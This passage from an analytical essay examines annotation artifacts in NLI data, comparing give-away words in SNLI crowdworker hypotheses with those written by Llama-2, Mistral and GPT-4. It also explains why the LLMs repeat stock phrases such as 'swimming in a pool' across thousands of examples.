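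Exchanging the probabilities of "swimming" and "sleeping" shows the same thing. If "sleeping" were as reliable as "swimming", its rule would still label only 34% or 35% of the SNLI pairs correctly. The "swimming" rule would still label 43% of the GPT-4 pairs correctly if that word were only as reliable as "sleeping".

Nor are these words unusual. Proebsting and Poliak list the ten most frequent give-away words for each label, thirty per writer. The average conditional probability of the thirty is 0.86 for SNLI and 0.88 for GPT-4. In SNLI they occur 7,195 times altogether, and in GPT-4's data 117,377 times, about sixteen times as often. (The averages were bound to be fairly close, since the list admits only words with a probability of at least 0.8. But nothing in the way the list was made forces the frequencies apart.)

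All thirty SNLI words together would raise accuracy less than "swimming" alone does in GPT-4's data. If a classifier predicts entailment by default, the twenty words that point to neutral or contradiction would raise its accuracy to about 37%, assuming that no hypothesis contains two of them. Most of naive Bayes's gain on SNLI must therefore come from rarer or weaker clues.

Phrases can be more reliable than single words, but they usually cover fewer examples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that the word pairs "nobody is" and "nobody has" occur only in contradictions, a conditional probability of exactly 1. But "Nobody" appears only 592 times in Proebsting and Poliak's portion of SNLI, so no phrase that begins with it could cover more than 1.3% of the contradictions there. GPT-4's "swimming in a pool"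 is a rare example of a phrase that is both reliable and high in coverage.

### Two words for Mistral

Two words are enough to label most of Mistral's hypotheses correctly. The rule is to answer "entailment" if a hypothesis contains "There", "contradiction" if it contains "The", and "neutral" otherwise. Both words begin sample answers in the prompt, and because they are capitalized, they nearly always begin the hypothesis too.

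"There" appears 16,707 times, 99% of them (about 16,540) in entailments. "The" appears 38,491 times, 81% of them (about 31,178) in contradictions. If no hypothesis contains both words, guessing entailment for "there" and contradiction for "the" would label 55,198 hypotheses with 86% accuracy.

That leaves 78,431 hypotheses, which the rule labels neutral. The number it gets right depends on how many neutral hypotheses contain "There" or "The", which the published counts do not show. The two words appear about 7,480 times in hypotheses that don't have the label they predict. The rule gets 37,063 of the 44,543 neutral hypotheses right if all of those uses are in neutral hypotheses, and all 44,543 right if none are. Its accuracy on the whole training set is therefore between 63% and 69%.

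Naive Bayes scored 80% on Mistral's evaluation hypotheses when it could use every word. Two words thus provide roughly two thirds to three quarters of the classifier's improvement over chance.

"Neutral" works well as the default because the two words remove 70% of the contradictions and 37% of the entailments. Neutral hypotheses make up about half of what remains, even though neither word is typical of them. A naive Bayes classifier with only these two words might not do as well, because it would have no reason to prefer "neutral" for a hypothesis that contains neither word. The rule's accuracy is therefore not an estimate of the two-word result in Proebsting and Poliak's experiment.

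The BERT model in their experiment ignores capitals, so it can't distinguish "The" from "the". But it does use word order, so it can get the same information from a "the" at the start of a sentence.

Ten well-chosen words might do better than the ten with the highest chi-squared scores, because the test scores each word without accounting for its overlap with the others. In GPT-4's data, "pool" scores about 22,000, not far below "swimming", and a rule based on "pool" alone would add 9.5 points. But Proebsting and Poliak report in their preprint that more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions contain "swimming in a pool". With "swimming" already on the list, fewer than 4,700 uses of "pool" could still help, adding at most about 3.5 points. A list of ten that includes both words therefore uses two places for largely the same hypotheses. Naive Bayes makes this slightly worse by treating the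 two words as independent evidence.

### A test that combines probability and count

The conditional probability p(l|w) alone is thus a poor guide to how useful a word is. Many earlier studies ranked words by *pointwise mutual information*, the logarithm of p(l|w) / p(l). When the labels are equally common, p(l) is constant, so this gives the same ranking as p(l|w). Such a ranking needs an arbitrary minimum count to exclude rare words.

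Gardner and colleagues' z-score, used earlier to compare "sleeping" with "opposing", doesn't need one because it divides a word's tilt toward a label by the tilt that a word used that many times would typically show by chance.

If a word's remaining uses divide evenly between the other two labels, its chi-squared score (χ²) is exactly the square of its z-score. "Swimming" has a z-score of about 159 and "sleeping" about 45, and squaring these gives the 25,000 and 2,000 from before. When the remaining uses divide unevenly, χ² is somewhat larger because it also measures that imbalance.

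With Gardner and colleagues' bar at a z of about 5, the tilt a word needs to pass depends on how common it is:

- with 100 uses, 57% of them must have the same label
- with 1,747 uses, like "sleeping" in SNLI, 39%
- with 38,491 uses, like "The" in Mistral's data, just under 35%

A word used only a dozen times can't pass, even if every use has the same label. "For" and "to" pass in SNLI with only a slight skew in their labels, but in GPT-4's data they strongly predict neutral, at 0.89 and 0.85.

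The test also ranks some words in the opposite order from conditional probability. In Llama's data, "someone" has the highest possible conditional probability and a z of about 90, while "person" has a lower probability, 0.81, and a higher z, about 151. The higher z for "person" agrees with the one-word rules.

A high z-score shows that a word's tilt toward a label is unlikely to be luck, but not that the word is useful for predicting the label. If the full SNLI corpus, with about four times as many pairs, had the same word and label proportions, the z-score for "sleeping" would double to about 90, but its coverage and the accuracy of its one-word rule would stay the same. The z-scores here are comparable only because the four training sets are the same size.

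### Is every tilt a fault?

The one-third standard reflects Gardner and colleagues' view that no single word should give any information about the label in a task meant to test understanding. They therefore consider *every* correlation between one word and a label spurious, even the one between "amazing" and favourable film reviews. Most reviews that contain the word are favourable, but a competent reader knows that it can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and doesn't judge by the word alone. Gardner and colleagues accept that the correlation is useful for simply sorting reviews, but object to it in a test of whether a machine understands them.

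Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that words will correlate with labels in almost any data, including data that nobody would call biased. He uses a miniature grammar for restaurant reviews in which every sentence has a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. Suppose, using invented proportions, that 90% of favourable reviewers write "is delicious" and the rest write "isn't disappointing", while 90% of unfavourable reviewers write "is disappointing" and the rest "isn't delicious". A review containing "delicious" then has a 0.9 probability of being labelled favourable, which would make "delicious" a give-away word. To remove the correlation without creating another, half the reviewers on each side would have to use the negated form, and people don't write like that.

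Eisenstein contrasts this with a correlation between "pizza" and favourable reviews that arises because the reviewers like pizza. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" doesn't change the sentiment, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Both words fail Gardner and colleagues' test, but only the correlation with "pizza" is likely to disappear among reviewers with other tastes. Counting words can't distinguish the two cases, so Eisenstein concludes that identifying harmful correlations requires knowledge of the subject.

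The standard that no single word should predict the label can also seem too lenient. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) give a four-phrase training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once under each label, so none predicts the label on its own. A model could still memorise the phrases without learning what "not" does, and would then probably get "not very good" wrong because it has learned that "very good" is positive. If single words are suspect because context can change their meaning, then pairs and longer phrases are suspect for the same reason. But if no combination of words predicted the label, a model could learn nothing from the dataset.

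Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, answer Gardner and colleagues using two ideas from the study of causation. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that an example's label would change if one replaced the word with something else that fits. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that putting the word into an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, and a good model should ignore it. The word "not", however, is often necessary for a contradiction without being sufficient for one, so even a perfect reader has to use it. For example, if the premise says that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, "The differential will not grow" contradicts it, but a reader can't tell the label if "not" is blanked out. On this view, a model goes wrong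 when it relies on "not" and ignores the rest of the sentence.

Joshi and colleagues add that both sources of correlation can be present at once. In NLI data, "not" correlates with contradiction partly because of its meaning and partly because crowdworkers tended to write contradictions by negating the premise.

These objections are serious, but they apply to some of the LLMs' give-away words much more than others. For the hiking caption, Mistral wrote the contradiction "The women are shopping for clothes" and the entailment "There are people in nature." Rewriting these as "Two women are shopping for clothes" and "People are in nature" changes neither label. So "The" and "There", Mistral's two strongest clues, are about as irrelevant to the label as a director's name, and they count as spurious by any definition.

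"Swimming" is harder to classify. If "standing" replaced "swimming" in GPT-4's "Two women are swimming in a pool", the women would still be in a pool instead of the wilderness. In a shorter sentence, the verb might decide the label. Some skew toward the contradiction label is also unavoidable for words like "sleeping", which contradict almost any Flickr caption.

That can justify a word being a reliable sign of contradiction, but not its appearing in so many examples. A false caption can mention any of hundreds of activities, and nothing about photographs or the meaning of "swimming" requires a third of GPT-4's false captions to mention it. If a writer varied the activity, each word could still be a 90% reliable sign of contradiction, but a classifier using only ten words would do little better than guessing, as it did on the crowdworkers' data.

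## Which shortcuts are the crowd's and which are new?

We call a shortcut feature in LLM-written data *inherited* if crowdworker-written data also has it, and *new* if not. "Inherited" describes only this resemblance, which could have several causes.

One way to separate the crowd's shortcuts from new ones is to train a hypothesis-only classifier on the crowd's hypotheses and test it on an LLM's. The classifier has learned only the crowd's shortcuts, so any accuracy above chance has to come from shortcuts that appear in both sets. If a classifier trained on the LLM's own hypotheses does better on that test, the LLM has probably added shortcuts of its own. The other way is to directly compare the words that give away the label in each set.

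### Training on one writer, testing on another

Proebsting and Poliak tested each classifier on all four evaluation sets. Each cell below gives the accuracy of naive Bayes, then of BERT. Guessing would score about 0.33.

| Trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama-2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| Llama-2 | 0.49 / 0.58 | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.81 |
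| Mistral | 0.45 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.77 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.64 / 0.72 |
| GPT-4 | 0.51 / 0.65 | 0.69 / 0.73 | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.92 / 0.96 |

Every classifier beats chance on every set, so each pair of writers shares some clues. On each set, the classifier trained on the same writer's hypotheses does best, so each writer also has clues that the others lack or use differently.

The most surprising figures are in the top row. Classifiers trained only on SNLI label GPT-4's hypotheses more accurately (0.82 and 0.88) than SNLI's own crowd-written ones (0.64 and 0.72).

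This can happen because a classifier's accuracy depends on how often the clues it has learned appear in the test data. Suppose a certain clue appears in 5% of crowdworkers' contradictions and 40% of GPT-4's. If the crowd's data contains tens of thousands of examples, 5% is enough for a classifier trained on it to learn the clue. The classifier would then recognise 40% of GPT-4's contradictions by this clue alone, but only 5% of the crowd's.

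Several words seem to lean mildly towards one label in SNLI and strongly towards it in GPT-4's data. In GPT-4's hypotheses, p(entailment|w) is 0.85 for "person" and 0.97 for "outdoors". Neither word is on Proebsting and Poliak's list of SNLI's ten most frequent give-away words for entailment. That list includes words with only ten uses, and "person" and "outdoors" are surely more common than that in SNLI, so they must score below 0.8 there. "For" and "to" lean only slightly towards neutral in SNLI but strongly in GPT-4's data. A naive Bayes classifier trained on SNLI learns all these mild leanings, and GPT-4's hypotheses follow them far more consistently than the workers' did.

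### Why the transfer looks one-sided

Classifiers trained on an LLM's hypotheses and tested on SNLI score much lower, between 0.45 and 0.65. This is expected from the example above, since a clue that covers 40% of GPT-4's contradictions would cover only 5% of the crowd's. A clue that only GPT-4 uses would not help at all on SNLI.

But the raw figures exaggerate the difference, because SNLI's hypotheses are hard for any hypothesis-only classifier to label. Even BERT trained on SNLI itself reaches an accuracy of only 0.72. A fairer measure is the share of the possible gain over chance that a classifier achieves when trained on another writer's hypotheses, (a − 1/3) / (b − 1/3), where a is that classifier's accuracy and b is the accuracy of one trained on the same writer it is tested on.

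| Trained on → tested on | Naive Bayes (%) | BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI → GPT-4 | 83 | 87 |
| GPT-4 → SNLI | 58 | 82 |
| SNLI → Llama-2 | 65 | 64 |
| Llama-2 → SNLI | 51 | 64 |
| SNLI → Mistral | 66 | 60 |
| Mistral → SNLI | 38 | 46 |

By this measure, BERT does about equally well in both directions for GPT-4 and Llama. Training on GPT-4's hypotheses gives BERT most of what it can learn about SNLI's labels from SNLI's own hypotheses. Naive Bayes still does better in one direction than the other, and for Mistral so does BERT.

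The difference between the two classifiers makes sense if the LLMs share the crowd's strategies more than its vocabulary. Naive Bayes can use only the exact words it was trained on. BERT's pretraining taught it which words have similar meanings, so what it learns from GPT-4's "individuals" may help with an SNLI worker's "humans". (This isn't a clean test of the idea, since BERT also uses word order and ignores capitals.)

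The table of accuracies also shows roughly how much the new clues help. On GPT-4's hypotheses, training on GPT-4's data instead of SNLI raises accuracy by 10 points for naive Bayes and 8 for BERT. The gains are larger for Llama (18 and 21 points) and Mistral (16 and 21). So GPT-4's dataset, which is the easiest to label without the premise, also has the clues most like the crowd's.

These gains probably understate how useful the new clues would be by themselves. A false caption about someone sleeping in a library contains "sleeping", which the classifier would have learned from SNLI, and "library", which it probably wouldn't have. "Library" adds nothing to accuracy there because "sleeping" is enough.

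Some of the 21 points for Llama and Mistral, however, may reflect wrong labels instead of new writing habits. More than a quarter of the two models' entailments failed the hand check. If such a hypothesis adds an unsupported detail, a classifier trained on SNLI may reasonably call it neutral and be marked wrong. A classifier trained on the LLM's own data would learn to repeat the mistake.

### Do the LLMs share clues with one another?

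Proebsting and Poliak noticed that classifiers trained on one LLM's hypotheses did better on the other LLMs' hypotheses than on SNLI, and suggested that the LLMs might have similar biases. The pattern is clear for two of the three LLMs. BERT trained on Llama's hypotheses scores 0.70 on Mistral's and 0.81 on GPT-4's, but 0.58 on SNLI. Trained on Mistral's, it scores 0.77 on Llama's and 0.72 on GPT-4's, but 0.51 on SNLI. The pattern is weaker for GPT-4. BERT trained on its hypotheses scores 0.73 on Llama's and 0.68 on Mistral's, and the Mistral score is barely higher than the 0.65 on SNLI.

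Even the clear cases are weaker evidence than they look. Every classifier scores low on SNLI, so a low score there doesn't show that the LLMs are alike. A more informative test keeps the test set fixed and compares classifiers trained on hypotheses from different other writers. If the LLMs shared biases that people lack, a classifier tested on one LLM's hypotheses should score higher when trained on another LLM's hypotheses than when trained on the crowd's.

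On Mistral's test set, classifiers trained on another LLM's data score 3 to 6 points higher than those trained on the crowd-written SNLI. Results on Llama's test set are mixed. BERT scores higher after training on data from Mistral (0.77) or GPT-4 (0.73) than on SNLI (0.70), but naive Bayes scores lower after training on Mistral's data (0.61) than on SNLI (0.67). On GPT-4's test set, classifiers trained on SNLI score highest, 5 to 7 points above those trained on Llama's data and 16 to 18 above those trained on Mistral's. Averaged over all twelve comparisons, classifiers trained on another LLM's data score about 2 points lower than those trained on SNLI. These results give little support to a bias common to LLMs in general, although Llama and Mistral may share something that the crowd lacks.

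Researchers disagree in a similar way about other kinds of writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that more than 70 language models often gave very similar answers to open-ended questions, sometimes with long passages in common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the study judged similarity against pairs of answers to different questions, which have little in common anyway. When they looked at answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs passed the study's threshold for high similarity. The study's original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some effect remained. But nobody had collected human answers to the same questions, so the study could not show that the models were more alike than people would have been.

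The SNLI experiment includes human answers to the same request. In this narrow task, they predict GPT-4's habits better than either of the other two LLMs' answers do.

A finer measurement comes from Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, who compared answers by 18 LLMs to 279 open-ended prompts. For each of 25 measures they computed

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra),

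where D_inter is the average distance between two models' answers to the same prompt, D_intra that between two answers by one model, and D_random that between randomly paired answers to any prompts. If N is 1, a second model's answer is no more different than a second answer from the same model. If N is 0, it is as different as a random answer. For overall meaning, the distances are 0.895, 0.176 and 0.101 for random pairs, different models and the same model, which gives an N of 0.91. For BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, N is only 0.34, and for the way an answer opens it is 0.12. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models "say similar things in different words".

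If this were also true of hypotheses, BERT should have a particular advantage over naive Bayes when both are trained on one LLM's hypotheses and tested on another's. BERT is 16 points ahead when trained on Mistral and tested on Llama, but the two classifiers tie from Llama to Mistral, and BERT is a point behind from GPT-4 to Mistral.

### The give-away words, label by label

Proebsting and Poliak list each writer's ten most frequent give-away words per label, and these lists show more concretely what the writers have in common. The table sorts some of these words by the strategy they seem to reflect. A dash means that none of the writer's ten words for that label fits the strategy.

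| Label and strategy | SNLI workers | Llama-2 | Mistral | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment: a more general word | Humans, activity, interacting | person, activity, vehicle | outdoors, multiple | person, individuals, activity |
| Neutral: an added aim or feeling | win, sad | trying, practicing, fun | trying, fun | enjoying, practicing |
| Neutral: an added relationship | owner | – | friends | friends, couple, team |
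| Neutral: a modifier or superlative | tall, professional, favorite | – | – | – |
| Neutral: a statement of possibility | – | – | may, could | – |
| Contradiction: negation | Nobody, No | – | not, no | – |
| Contradiction: an incompatible activity | sleeping, asleep | sleeping, signing | sitting | swimming, reading, sleeping |
| Contradiction: a different subject | cats | cat, celebrity | – | cat |

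The strategies overlap a good deal, but few of the exact words do. SNLI's thirty words include only three of GPT-4's ("activity", "interacting" and "sleeping"), three of Mistral's and two of Llama's. Llama and GPT-4 share eight, Llama and Mistral five, and Mistral and GPT-4 three. The three words that SNLI and GPT-4 share occur 4,953 times in GPT-4's training hypotheses, so they appear in fewer than 4% of them, which is too few to explain an accuracy of 0.82. Most of the transfer must come from words that are weaker clues in SNLI.

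A dash means only that a word missed the list, and the lists stop at very different frequencies. GPT-4's tenth word for contradiction has 1,274 uses, whereas "Nobody" has 592 in SNLI, so GPT-4 could have used "Nobody" as often as the workers did without the word making its list. The lists are better evidence of new clues, because a word that is frequent in an LLM's data but missing from SNLI's list must be either rarer or less reliable in SNLI.

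For *entailment*, the workers left hardly any strong clues. Their ten give-away words occur 422 times in total, compared with about 20,000 times for Mistral's ten, 39,000 for GPT-4's and 45,000 for Llama's. Workers and LLMs both often chose a more general word, but the workers used many such words, while GPT-4 relied on a few. "Individual", "individuals" and "Individuals" together occur 10,606 times in its data, while "Humans", the workers' most frequent give-away word for this label, occurs 128 times in theirs. Exact numbers are more clearly a new shortcut. Workers tended to replace them with "some" or "at least", but "Three" in Llama's hypotheses and "three" and "four" in Mistral's are signs of entailment.

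SNLI's *neutral* list shares no words with any LLM's, although the crowd workers and the LLMs all added details that the caption neither states nor excludes. The workers' words include physical traits and superlatives, whereas the LLMs' are mostly about aims, enjoyment and company. The two are more similar when pairs of words are considered. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* lists "going to", "waiting for" and "practicing for" among SNLI's strong clues for neutral. "Going" is a give-away word for Llama and Mistral, and "practicing" is one for Llama and GPT-4.

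Mistral's "may" and "could" are different. For each word, the conditional probability of the neutral label is 0.98, and "may" alone occurs in about 8% of Mistral's neutral hypotheses. The instructions ask for a caption that *might be* true, and Mistral seems to have put the uncertainty into the caption itself. To take an invented example, a worker might write that a man is waiting for his wife, while Mistral might write that he may be waiting for someone. Mistral's version is an odd neutral hypothesis because it is arguably true of any man whom the original caption doesn't show doing something else.

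For *contradiction*, Proebsting and Poliak describe negation as common to people and LLMs, but Mistral's list is the only LLM list with any obvious negation words. The word "not" appears in about 17% of Mistral's contradictions, compared with about 1% for "Nobody" in the contradictions crowd workers wrote for SNLI.

Incompatible activities are more widely shared. "Sleeping" is a give-away word for SNLI, Llama and GPT-4, and all three replace the dogs in the photos with cats. Each LLM also has its own stock scenes. GPT-4 sends people to the swimming pool or the library, and Mistral puts them on a bench. Llama often writes contradictions about show business. The words "celebrity", "fashion", "red", "signing" and "autographs" occur about 8,500 times altogether, with "red" presumably coming from "red carpet". None of these five words is on SNLI's list. Llama is still using the crowd's method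 of choosing an incompatible activity, such as signing autographs when the premise describes hiking in the wilderness, but a classifier trained on SNLI would have had little chance to learn the celebrity scene.

Crowd workers and LLMs share some formulaic strategies that leave no clue to the label in the hypothesis. In their study of stereotypes, Proebsting and Poliak looked at which hypothesis words go with which premise words, and found that both workers and LLMs sometimes contradicted a caption by changing the person's gender. When a premise mentions women, "men" is typical of the contradictions in SNLI, Llama's data and GPT-4's. But "men" contradicts the premise only if the premise is about women, so the word doesn't reveal the label to a classifier that is given only the hypothesis.

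### Where the resemblance could come from

The simplest explanation for the shared clues is that the crowd workers and the LLMs had the same instructions and sample answers. The sample for a false caption put the pets on a couch, and "couch" is a give-away word for contradiction in both SNLI and Mistral's data. Both the workers and Mistral may have taken the word from the sample, so Mistral need not have learned it from the crowd. No SNLI workers wrote without the samples, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the samples from the effect of the task.

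The task also encourages certain strategies, because the captions describe people doing visible things and there are only a few easy ways to write a sentence that must, may or cannot be true of such a scene. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* attributes the workers' negations to ease, since changing "A boy in a large pool" to "Nobody is in a pool" takes almost no thought. An LLM doesn't use such shortcuts to save effort, but a model trained on human writing is likely to assign high probability to sentences that come easily to many people.

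The remaining possibility is that the LLMs learned the crowd's habits from SNLI itself. Their hypotheses share few words with the workers' hypotheses, but that does not rule it out.

Searches of public training data have found little of SNLI. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) describes a search of four large text collections for test examples from 82 datasets. An example counted as found if a single document contained all its parts, which for SNLI are the premise and the hypothesis. The search found 0.04% of SNLI's test pairs in C4, 0.08% in OSCAR, 1.11% in The Pile and 1.22% in RedPajama. It found over half of the test pairs from SICK, another NLI dataset, in RedPajama, so the method can detect a dataset that is present.

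Talman and Chatzikyriakidis got a similar result for MultiNLI, SNLI's successor. They searched the published training data of the language model OLMo 2 for 448 MultiNLI hypotheses of at least 13 words and found 18. They left out shorter ones because a sentence such as "The man is asleep" turns up in any large collection of text. Excluding short hypotheses is a serious limitation for SNLI, whose hypotheses average about eight words.

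Neither search can establish whether GPT-4, Llama-2 or Mistral was trained on SNLI, because their developers have not published their training data. Exact matching also misses paraphrases and reformatted copies. A model could also have been trained on SNLI after pretraining. The 82 datasets came from PromptSource, a public repository that turns datasets, including SNLI, into prompts for language models. Fine-tuning on the SNLI prompts would have exposed a model to the dataset's examples even if its web data contained none.

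GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick still left MultiNLI's clues in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's newly written pairs. Memorised hypotheses can't explain this, because the premises were too recent for the models to have seen anybody's hypotheses for them. The clues could have come from exposure to MultiNLI during training or from the prompts alone.

A direct test would be to have an LLM with public training data write the hypotheses, after checking that the data contains no SNLI. Proebsting and Poliak could not do this because the open-data models of the time failed at entailment. Such models have since improved, and the larger of two OLMo 3 models labelled at least 98% of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's new pairs correctly. Writing a good hypothesis is harder than labelling one, but the test is probably feasible now.

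Until someone tests this directly, the instructions and the task seem sufficient to explain the shared strategies. Exposure to SNLI would matter more for explaining finer resemblances, such as the many weak biases that GPT-4 shares with the crowd. These resemblances are strongest in GPT-4, the model whose training data is least known.

### Crowd data since 2023

Human baselines more recent than SNLI are harder to obtain because crowdworkers may have used LLMs to write their answers. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in natural language processing, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 said they had noticed LLM-generated ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, perhaps because they had run more studies or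 knew better what to look for.

Respondents mostly relied on an AI-like style and suspiciously fast completion, neither of which proves LLM use. Researchers who had run into the problem may also have been more likely to answer the survey. But nearly all of the 44 had anticipated LLM use and still got LLM text. Six of them kept it in their data without special treatment, so some published "human" datasets probably contain it.

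LLM use by crowd workers seems especially common on Mechanical Turk, where SNLI's workers were recruited. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey there and on Prolific, a rival platform, in July and August 2025. They suspected fewer than 10% of the participants on Prolific of using LLMs, compared with more than 80% on Mechanical Turk, mainly because of copying and pasting. Each group had only about 50 people, the survey asked them to give opinions about drones rather than write captions, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm their suspicions. Still, the gap between the platforms is too large to be a sampling accident.

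A new crowd-written version of SNLI would be a poor replacement for the old one in this experiment. Classifiers trained on it might transfer very well to GPT-4's hypotheses only because an LLM had written some of the training data.

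## Why do LLMs repeat the same phrases across thousands of examples?

Many of the LLMs' give-away words come from stock phrases. Proebsting and Poliak report more than 10,000 uses of "swimming in a pool" in GPT-4's training set and more than 10,000 of "sitting on a bench" in Mistral's. Each set has 44,543 contradictions, or false captions, so more than one in five of GPT-4's describe somebody swimming in a pool.

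The figure for Mistral seems too high, because the same paper counts only 8,545 uses of "bench", and a phrase can't be more common than a word it contains. Even by that count, "bench" appears in about one in six of Mistral's contradictions.

### One answer for thousands of captions

A contradiction only has to describe something that can't be happening in the photo, and people can rarely do two things at once. SNLI's instructions explained their sample answer by noting that dogs can't be both running and sitting. "Two women are swimming in a pool" contradicts the hiking caption for the same reason. It would also contradict a caption about two women cooking or crossing a street, and with a different subject it works for men, children or dogs. It fails only if the caption puts them in the water or leaves unclear what they are doing.

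No formula for the other two labels works for quite as many captions. "People are outdoors" is true of hikers but not of people in a kitchen, and a neutral detail such as "training for a race" has to suit the activity in the caption.

Checking the labels doesn't reveal the repetition, because each example is correct. Proebsting and Poliak checked a sample of 100 GPT-4 contradictions by hand, and all were correct. If that sample was typical, more than 20 of the 100 contained "swimming in a pool". A program that deletes duplicate sentences would also miss many of the repeats, because the sentence's subject changes with the caption.

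### The same choice, 44,543 times

Each request to an LLM contained the same instructions, one new caption and no record of earlier answers. GPT-4 therefore wrote each of its 44,543 false captions as if it were the first, and its likelihood of using a given phrase changed only with the new caption.

A moderate preference for a phrase can produce thousands of repetitions. If GPT-4's chance of writing "swimming in a pool" averaged 25% across 44,543 captions, the phrase would be expected to appear about 11,100 times, and the actual count would rarely differ from that by more than 200. With ten times as many captions, the phrase would appear about 111,000 times.

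An LLM answering one caption at a time can't notice that it is repeating a sentence, as a person usually would, so it couldn't have followed the warning against reusing sentences that SNLI's workers received, as Proebsting and Poliak acknowledge. It could follow an instruction to choose an unusual activity, but every request would contain that same instruction, and the model might choose the same unusual activity each time.

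### What the sampling settings did

Proebsting and Poliak used a temperature of 0.75 and a top-p of 0.9, which made the phrases the model was already most likely to produce even more frequent. The table shows the effect in an invented case with five possible activities, each treated as a single token.

| Activity | Model's own probability | After temperature 0.75 | After top-p 0.9 | Uses in 44,543 captions, without → with the settings |
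|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 17,800 → 22,200 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 11,100 → 11,900 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 6,700 → 6,000 |
| D | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 5,300 → 4,500 |
| E | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0 | 3,600 → 0 |

The temperature moves probability from the rarer activities to A. The probabilities of the first three activities then add up to 0.85, which is below the top-p threshold of 0.9, and adding D brings the total to 0.94. The program therefore discards E and rescales the probabilities of the other four.

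The two settings only magnify existing differences in probability. Activity A was already the most likely, and it would have appeared in 17,800 captions without them. If all five activities had started at a probability of 0.20, neither setting would have changed them.

The sharpening can be considerable when one option is much more likely than each of many others. Suppose one activity has a probability of 10% and ninety others have 1% each. Together, the two settings raise the first activity's probability to 21%. False captions in practice may be closer to this case than to the one with five options, since there are hundreds of activities to choose from. Proebsting and Poliak used only one combination of settings, so it is not possible to tell from their data how many of the 10,000 swimming pools that combination added.

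Experiments suggest that much of the repetition would remain under less restrictive settings. *Artificial Hivemind* tested 25 LLMs at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities as they are, and a top-p of 0.9. Each LLM answered each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The researchers compared the answers by their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, on a scale where 1 means the same. The average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 for 79% of the model-request pairs.

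Schaeffer and colleagues criticise the conclusions drawn from that test, but they found repetition much like GPT-4's repeated swimming pools. Using the same settings, they asked each of 15 newer models 50 times to write a metaphor about time. Of the 750 answers, 604 compared time to a river. The share was 90% in the answers the original researchers collected from 43 other models. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may not be any more repetitive here than people are.

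Yun, An and colleagues likewise report in *The Price of Format* that chat models keep giving similar answers at high temperatures. They partly attribute this to the template that marks who is speaking in a chat, which narrows the range of answers. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work in which raising the temperature did little for the novelty of the text but made it noticeably less coherent. In a benchmark, less coherent text could mean more wrong labels.

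### A single, very prolific writer

Human writers repeat themselves too. A few people often write a large part of a crowdsourced dataset, and in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether such people leave recognisable patterns. They studied three datasets for which they had the workers' identities, MultiNLI and the multiple-choice question sets OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA.

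They first trained BERT to identify which of a dataset's five most productive workers, if any, had written an example. Its F1 score (maximum 1) was 0.76 to 0.91 for the top workers on CommonsenseQA and 0.8 for the top worker on OpenBookQA, who had written 24% of that dataset. On MultiNLI, the score stayed below 0.5.

Geva and colleagues then tested whether BERT had learned the task or the writers' styles. They trained it on questions from some workers and tested it on questions from others. On OpenBookQA, its accuracy was up to 23 percentage points lower than on a random split of the same size. To check whether the unfamiliar workers' questions were just harder, they took each dataset's top five workers separately and moved 10% to 30% of each worker's examples from the test set into the training set. Accuracy on that worker's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA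 and CommonsenseQA, so BERT had needed to see the writer's style. On MultiNLI the change was marginal.

An LLM that writes a whole dataset is like a crowdworker who writes every example, so part of BERT's 96% accuracy on GPT-4's hypotheses may come from all of them having the same author.

But MultiNLI suggests that a prolific human can be much less predictable than an LLM. Its most productive worker wrote roughly 38,600 of the 402,517 examples that Geva and colleagues studied (9.6%). That is more than a quarter of what each LLM wrote for the SNLI experiment, yet BERT had trouble recognising this person's work. The comparison is loose, because recognising a writer is a different task from guessing a label, and MultiNLI's premises are more varied than photo captions. A better test would be to train a hypothesis-only classifier on this worker's examples. If it scored far below the classifiers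 trained on an LLM's examples, the number of writers could not be the whole explanation.

### Where the preferences come from

Why does GPT-4 write the same false caption so often when thousands of others would do? An LLM starts as a *base model*, trained to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, in which some scenes and phrases are much more common than others. Its developers then train it to be a useful assistant. They usually begin with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. *Preference training* often follows, in which people or other models compare answers and the LLM learns to produce the kind they favour.

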